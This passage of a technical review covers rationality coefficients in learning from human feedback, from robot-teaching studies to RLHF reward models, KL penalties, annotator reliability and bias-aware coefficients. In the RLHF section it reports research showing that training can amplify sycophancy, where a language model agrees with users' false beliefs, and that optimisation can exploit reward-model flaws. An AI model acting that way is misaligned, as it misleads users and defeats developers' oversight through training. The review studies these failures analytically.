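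In each of 35 trials, the researchers fitted the coefficients to one person's feedback on four reward functions. They then tested the fitted learner on the fifth, comparing it with a learner that assumed a coefficient of 1.

| What the learner used | Result of fitting the coefficients | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Lower regret | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
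| Either type, chosen by the learner | Lower regret, with a particularly large benefit | 0.0001 |

People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so the coefficient mattered little for them. When the learner could choose what to ask, the fitted coefficients showed which type of feedback was more reliable. The earlier simulations suggest this is why the benefit was so large.

The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the paired t-tests treat the 35 trials as independent although each person contributed five. With one result per person, the lowest p-value a sign test (which counts only how many people improved) could give is 0.016, if all seven improved. Everyone gave all their demonstrations before any comparisons, so practice with the reward functions may have made the comparisons easier.

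A study this small can show that fitting the coefficient helps in a task like this one, where one type of feedback is much harder to give than the other, but not how large the benefit would be for other people or tasks. It also provides little evidence about bias, because many of the mistakes may have been slips caused by the sliding marker, and a lower coefficient represents slips fairly well.

### A coefficient for each feature

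Two newer studies with real people address a mistake that a single coefficient handles badly, which is paying attention to some features of a task and neglecting others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee and concentrates so hard on keeping the cup upright that they forget to keep it away from a laptop. Their model gives each feature its own coefficient:

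$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\right).$$

Here $\tau$ is a path, $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the amount of feature $i$ along it, and $\theta_i$ is how much the person values that feature. This model can describe the person in the earlier example who noticed only one of two features. But the coefficient and the value appear only as a product, so we can't tell from the demonstrations whether someone forgot about the laptop or doesn't care about it.

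The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people usually keep a feature fairly constant if they are paying attention to it. It then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from these, it uses a high coefficient for the named feature and a low one for the rest. For the original demonstrations, it does the reverse.

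Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The new demonstrations improved the robot's paths by 2.1% of the difference in reward between the best and worst paths. When Merker and colleagues used equal coefficients for every feature, the same demonstrations made the paths worse by 1.7%, so the coefficients account for the whole difference. This is more direct evidence than the seven-person study provides, although the effect is small and the researchers always told people the right feature to focus on.

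The explanation may have mattered less than the coefficients. When Merker and colleagues also applied the unequal coefficients to demonstrations from people who had received no explanation, the differences between the groups were no longer significant. But in practice, there would be no basis for using those coefficients unless the robot had first told people what to focus on.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot discards what the original demonstrations implied about the neglected feature, which has much the same effect as setting that feature's coefficient to 0. In another study with 12 people, discarding this information improved the learned reward function after ten comparisons, and so did telling people which feature to focus on. Doing both helped more than the sum of their separate effects.

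However, if people consider only one feature when they answer, their answers don't show how it compares with the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of the explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. The weight vector could have a length of at most 1, so as the neglected feature's weight grew, the others shrank. Some participants also disliked focusing on one feature and preferred to balance them all. Anyone who balanced them while answering would have violated the robot's assumption that the other coefficients were 0.

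Horter and colleagues adjust the coefficient to counter bias in the training of language models. Another approach is to get people to give answers that fit the learner's model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment with ten people in each group, each of whom compared 50 pairs of short clips of behaviour. One group was trained to judge each clip by how far it fell short of the best possible behaviour. A learner that assumed people judge clips this way reached near-optimal performance more often with the trained group's answers than with a control group's. This training can only work if people can learn the rule and are willing to follow it.

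### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. Someone new to a film service might try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. Boltzmann choice describes a person who knows the value of each option but doesn't reliably choose the best one. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that it doesn't model learning. A newcomer, who doesn't yet know those values, might reliably choose the option they mistakenly believe is best.

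They study a person whose beliefs about the rewards gradually approach the truth and who chooses with a fixed, known coefficient. In the simplest case, the same options are available every time. The learner counts how often the person has chosen each option and estimates its reward as

$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln p_t(a) - \text{average of } \ln p_t \text{ over all options}\right) + \text{a constant},$$

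where $p_t(a)$ is the share of choices that went to option $a$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the total error of these estimates. If the person learns quickly enough, and keeps choosing every option often enough, the average error shrinks to 0 as the early mistakes become a smaller share of the data.

The proof assumes that the learner knows $\beta$, but a wrong value would only rescale the estimates, so the learner would still eventually rank the options correctly. Early on, the ranking can be wrong whatever coefficient the learner uses. If a newcomer has mostly watched comedies because they expected to like them, the learner will rank comedies highest with any positive coefficient, and only later choices can correct that.

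## What does the error do to language models trained on preferences?

Most of the learners described so far maximise the reward they inferred. Developers of language models usually also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Because this penalty has a fixed weight, the scale of the learned reward matters, and so does the rationality coefficient.

### From comparisons to a trained model

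Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard method, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives a score $r(x,y)$ to each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training minimises

$$\sum \ln\left(1 + \exp\left(-\left(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\right)\right)\right),$$

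where $y^+$ is the answer the annotator preferred and $y^-$ is the other one. This amounts to maximum likelihood with the two-option Boltzmann formula and a coefficient of 1, a combination that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model.

The developers then train the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained one and $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty. If training finds the exact optimum, the result is

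$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(r(x,y)/\lambda\right).$$

(Halpern and colleagues write $1/\lambda$ as $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with the annotators' rationality.)

As in the two-option example, a reward model that assumes $\hat\beta$ learns the true reward multiplied by $\beta^*/\hat\beta$. Putting this into the formula for $\pi$ gives the policy that the true reward would have produced with a different penalty weight:

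$$\lambda_{\text{effective}} = \lambda\,\frac{\hat\beta}{\beta^*}.$$

Suppose two answers start out equally likely, one is better by 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The developers assume a coefficient of 1.

| Annotators' true coefficient | Learned gap | Effective penalty weight | How often the trained model gives the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.67 | 65% |
| 1 (correctly assumed) | 1 | 0.5 | 88% |
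| 3 | 3 | 0.17 | 99.8% |

Training becomes too timid if it overestimates people's rationality and too aggressive if it underestimates it. By contrast, overestimation led the Bayesian learners in earlier sections to make rash decisions.

How much harm this does depends on what the penalty is for. If the penalty reflects a real downside of changing the model, both errors do harm. Training with the right coefficient improves the penalised objective by 0.217. The timid policy loses 0.093 of this gain and the aggressive one loses 0.057. But if the learned reward ranks answers correctly and changing the model is harmless, giving the better answer 99.8% of the time is an improvement.

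Developers use a penalty partly because strong optimisation can exploit flaws in reward models. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study how this affects sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. They prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with $\exp(r/\lambda)$ among the starting model's answers. Because of the exponential, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones.

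For example, suppose half of a model's answers correct a user's mistake and half agree with it. Annotators value every correction at 0.5. They value 90% of the agreeing answers at 0 and the other 10% at 2 because those answers are so charming. With the right coefficient and $\lambda = 1$, training leaves the share of agreeing answers at about 50%. If the annotators' coefficient is 3 and the developers assume 1, the share rises to 90%, because the error amplifies the effect of the annotators' existing weakness for charm.

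### When tuning the penalty is enough

Developers can reply that they never set $\lambda$ from theory, but try several values and keep the one that produces the best model. This method corrects a uniform error. In the table, setting $\lambda$ to 0.15 when the true coefficient is 0.3, or to 1.5 when it is 3, restores the probability of the better answer to 88%.

Setting a limit on the KL divergence instead of a penalty weight has the same effect. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that each policy trained with a penalty is also optimal when the limit is set to the divergence that policy reached. In the example, the 88% policy diverges from the starting model by 0.33 nats. If developers set the limit at 0.33 nats, all three learned gaps lead to the same policy.

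The coefficient also makes no difference in best-of-N sampling, because this method uses only the order of the scores. Developers have the language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score, without training the model further. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue more generally that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. They propose replacing the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier that predicts whether an answer will win a comparison.

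Their argument works for best-of-N but not for training with a KL penalty, where the result depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. Suppose three answers are equally likely before training and worth 0, 1 and 2, and $\lambda$ is 1. A model trained on these values gives the best answer 67% of the time. A model trained on 0, 1.9 and 2, which have the same order, gives it only 49% of the time. Retuning $\lambda$ can't fully repair this distortion, because it changes every gap by the same factor.

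Even when the error is uniform, a value of $\lambda$ that works well may stop working well when the labels change. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote among annotators and train on the winner. If three annotators each have a coefficient of 1 and one answer is better by 1, each annotator picks the better answer 73% of the time, but the majority picks it 82% of the time, so the learned gap rises from 1 to 1.53. Developers who switch to majority votes and keep the old $\lambda$ will therefore train about 50% more aggressively.

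### Noise and wrong assumptions about noise

Noisy labels do harm even if the developers know exactly how noisy they are. With a gap of 1, a single comparison by an annotator with a coefficient of 3 identifies the better answer 95% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.3, it takes a majority vote over about 120 comparisons to be equally reliable, and no choice of $\hat\beta$ reduces that number.

Adding noise to the labels and leaving $\hat\beta$ at 1 therefore doesn't isolate the harm from a wrong coefficient, as in the reward-repair experiment. Sun and colleagues include six levels of annotation noise among more than 12,000 training runs, but their aim is to compare types of reward model.

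The rationality coefficient can't be inferred from the accuracy of the labels alone, because accuracy also rises when the answers' rewards vary more. For normally distributed rewards, Sun and colleagues calculate that annotators label about 67% of pairs correctly when the coefficient times the standard deviation of the rewards is 1, and 78% when it is 2.

### When reliability differs between prompts or annotators

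A single penalty weight can't correct several different errors at once. Suppose annotators have a coefficient of 3 on easy prompts and 0.3 on hard ones, and the better answer is worth 1 more on both. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the trained model should give the better answer 88% of the time, but it does so 99.8% of the time on easy prompts and 65% on hard ones. Raising $\lambda$ to 1.5 brings easy prompts to 88% but lowers hard ones to 55%. Lowering it to 0.15 brings hard prompts to 88% but leaves the penalty with almost no effect on easy ones.

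In this example, the reward model still ranks the answers to each prompt correctly, so best-of-N would still work. But the ranking can also be wrong if annotators judge some qualities of an answer more reliably than others, such as style more reliably than accuracy. The same can happen with any learner that mixes sources of different reliability.

Differences between annotators distort the reward in another way. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), a reward model fits a pooled win probability, which is the average of the annotators' individual choice probabilities. Suppose two annotators with the same values each give half the labels, but one is careful, with a coefficient of 3, and the other is careless, with a coefficient of 0.3. The reward model has no information about who gave which label.

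| True gap | Careful annotator picks the better answer | Careless annotator picks it | Pooled share | Learned gap if β̂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 57% | 76% | 1.17 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 65% | 82% | 1.53 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 77% | 88% | 2.03 |

The true gap quadruples, but the learned gap less than doubles. When the gap is large, the careful annotator almost never makes a mistake, but the careless one still makes enough to keep the pooled share well below 100%. The pool behaves like an annotator whose coefficient falls as the gap grows.

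This can reverse a ranking even when both annotators agree on the order of the answers. Suppose four answers are worth 0, 2, 3 and 4, and the annotators repeatedly compare 4 with 0, 2 with 0, and 3 with 2. If the worst answer's learned score is set to 0, the best answer gets 2.03. The answer worth 2 gets 1.53, and the answer worth 3 gets 1.17 more than that, or 2.70, so it wrongly ranks first. As in the earlier reversals, neither a different $\hat\beta$ nor more labels for the same pairs would correct the ranking.

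The reversal wouldn't happen if the annotators compared every pair equally often. Halpern and colleagues explain that a flexible reward model would then rank answers by their Borda score, which is how often each one beats a randomly chosen rival. Here, better answers win more often with both annotators, so the order would be right. But Sun and colleagues point out that in real data each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to generalise from similar answers. How often this leads to reversals in practice is an open question.

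### Estimating reliability or weighting by it

Developers who know which annotator gave each label can estimate each annotator's coefficient. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) learn the reward and the coefficient together. They treat the coefficient as a function of information about the annotator, such as age or education. The standard method is the special case in which the coefficient is always 1.

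Part of the function must be known in advance to set the scale of the rewards. The function can be negative, which describes someone who tends to pick the worse answer. Half the annotators in the simulations did this, yet the method's 95% confidence intervals still contained the true parameters about 95% of the time with 200 to 600 comparisons. However, the method was given the right formula for the coefficient, including the known part.

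Liu and colleagues also show that estimating the coefficient adds uncertainty to the reward. A method that fixes the coefficient leaves out this uncertainty, so its confidence intervals can be too narrow. Their version of best-of-N accounts for the uncertainty by choosing the answer with the highest lower bound on its reward.

A simpler approach is to give unreliable annotators less weight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each annotator's part of the training loss by a reliability score, based on how consistently they answer repeated or rephrased questions. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates reliability from conflicts between annotators' labels and uses it to weight the language model's training.

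In the example with four answers, using a coefficient of 3 for one annotator's labels and 0.3 for the other's recovers the true values exactly. Giving the careful annotator's labels ten times as much weight instead doesn't correct the order. The answer worth 4 gets 3.84 and the answer worth 3 gets 5.75, which is a larger error than without the weighting.

### People who want different things

So far, the annotators have differed only in reliability. If they want different things, pooling their answers can do harm even when everyone has the same coefficient and the developers know what it is.

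Suppose 30% of users would gain 1 from answer A and nothing from answer B, and the other 70% would gain 0.1 from B and nothing from A. On average, A is worth 0.3 and B only 0.07. If everyone has a rationality coefficient of 1, A wins 55% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it first. If everyone has a coefficient of 10, B wins 51% and the model wrongly ranks it first. At that coefficient, the people who prefer A choose it almost every time, so their labels can't show how much more they care.

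Gölz and colleagues measure the worst possible loss of this kind. Their "distortion" is the average utility of the best policy divided by that of the policy a method produces, with unlimited comparisons and utilities between 0 and 1. They prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. Here $\beta$ is the users' true coefficient. Without a KL limit, the distortion of the standard method is at most the square of this expression.

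| Users' true coefficient | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the standard method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy whose answers people prefer to any other policy's at least half the time, and it does not use a reward model.

With a KL limit, the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with the coefficient. In Gölz and colleagues' example, almost all comparisons involve an answer C that the starting model hardly ever gives. The KL limit keeps the trained model from switching to C, so it can only choose between A and B, which the annotators almost never compared directly.

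In a numerical version with a coefficient of 10, nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and A and C at 0. Because of that person, B beats C slightly more often than A does, so the model learns to give B, although A is worth about 500 times as much on average. This happens only if A and B each make up less than about one in 20,000 of the answers annotators see. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the loss can be exponential when the compared answers come from the starting model.

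More information about each person can reduce these losses, but correcting $\hat\beta$ doesn't, because a wrong $\hat\beta$ isn't their cause. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator reveal the mix of preferences in a population.

### Calibrating each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested how much it helps to adjust for differences between real people. The main data set, PRISM, contains ratings from 0 to 100 that people from 75 countries gave to language models' answers. Raj trained one reward model on everyone's preferences, then described the ratings of each person $j$ with a straight line:

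$$\text{rating} = a_j \times \text{reward} + b_j + \text{noise}.$$

The offset $b_j$ is higher for generous raters. The slope $a_j$ shows how strongly a person's ratings respond to the model's reward, so it is the closest thing here to a rationality coefficient. The two differ because someone who uses more of the scale has a larger slope without necessarily being more consistent.

A line based on a few ratings is unreliable, so Raj moves each person's slope and offset towards the population average. The weight on the person's own estimate is $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + V)$, where $\tau^2$ measures how much people really differ and $V$ is the sampling error of the estimate. The table gives the root mean squared error in predicting held-out ratings by 1,394 people.

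| Method | Error in rating points |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.7 |
| Separate lines, moved towards the average | 23.3 |

Adjusting both the offsets and the slopes reduces the error by 8.6% compared with a single line. Adjusting only the offsets reduces it by 7.5%, so the slopes add about one percentage point. An offset cancels out when the same person compares two answers, so only the small gain from the slopes is relevant to the rationality coefficient.

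The reward model's accuracy at predicting which of two answers a person prefers stayed at 68.3% after the adjustment, because a line with a positive slope can't change the order of two answers. The average log loss on these comparisons fell by 5.7%, but the median change was close to zero. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of people with unusual offsets, which is puzzling because offsets should cancel in comparisons.

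Some evidence suggests that calibration matters more once a language model trains on the rewards. In one test, the uncorrected reward collapsed after the model's KL divergence from its starting point reached 1, while the corrected reward did not. Scale should matter in this kind of training, but the correction changed slopes and offsets together, so the test doesn't isolate the harm from assuming a single slope.

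Raj's results also raise doubts about predicting reliability from personal characteristics, as Liu and colleagues' method can do. Of six characteristics, including age, education and region, only gender had a statistically clear relationship with the fitted lines. It was related to the offset but not the slope, and explained less than 2% of the variation. However, individual calibration needs data from each person. It did worse than a single line for everyone at about three ratings per person and began to do better at five.

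### A coefficient for each comparison

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that one coefficient per annotator still assumes that a person is equally reliable in every context. Horter and colleagues go further and give each comparison its own coefficient. A second language model estimates the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice, and the coefficient is

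$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-k(\theta - D)\right)}.$$

In the main experiment, $k$ is 30 and $\theta$ is 0.4. The coefficient is then 0.95 when $D$ is 0.3 and 0.05 when $D$ is 0.5, so the formula works almost like a filter that removes suspicious labels.

The researchers used test questions for 29 cognitive biases, each with a correct answer and one that reflects the bias. To simulate biased annotators, they labelled the biased answer as the preferred one in a set share of comparisons. They then trained a reward model and a language model with 7 billion parameters, and tested the language model on 2,900 new questions. Before training, the language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time.

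| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers with a fixed coefficient of 1 | Correct answers with a coefficient for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for each correct one, fixed coefficients of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did as badly as 1, and so did coefficients chosen at random. To see why, suppose a question has three labels for the biased answer, each with coefficient $b$, and one for the correct answer, with coefficient $g$. The best-fitting reward favours the correct answer only if $g > 3b$. If all four labels have the same positive coefficient $\beta$, the biased answer's learned reward is higher by $\ln 3/\beta$, so lowering the coefficient widens the gap.

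The same condition explains a result from a smaller data set with 205 questions. When the coefficient depended only on how likely a question was to provoke bias, all the labels for a question had the same coefficient, so the model still learned to prefer the answer that most labels favored. It gave the correct answer 9.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% for a fixed coefficient. When the coefficient depended on the chosen answer, the model was correct 54.6% of the time.

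These experiments show that a fixed coefficient can fail badly when most labels are wrong, and a better fixed value wouldn't have helped. The improvement came from the second model's information about which labels to distrust. Correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that it recognised with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues didn't compare their method with deleting the suspicious labels, which might work about as well because their formula separates them so sharply from the rest.
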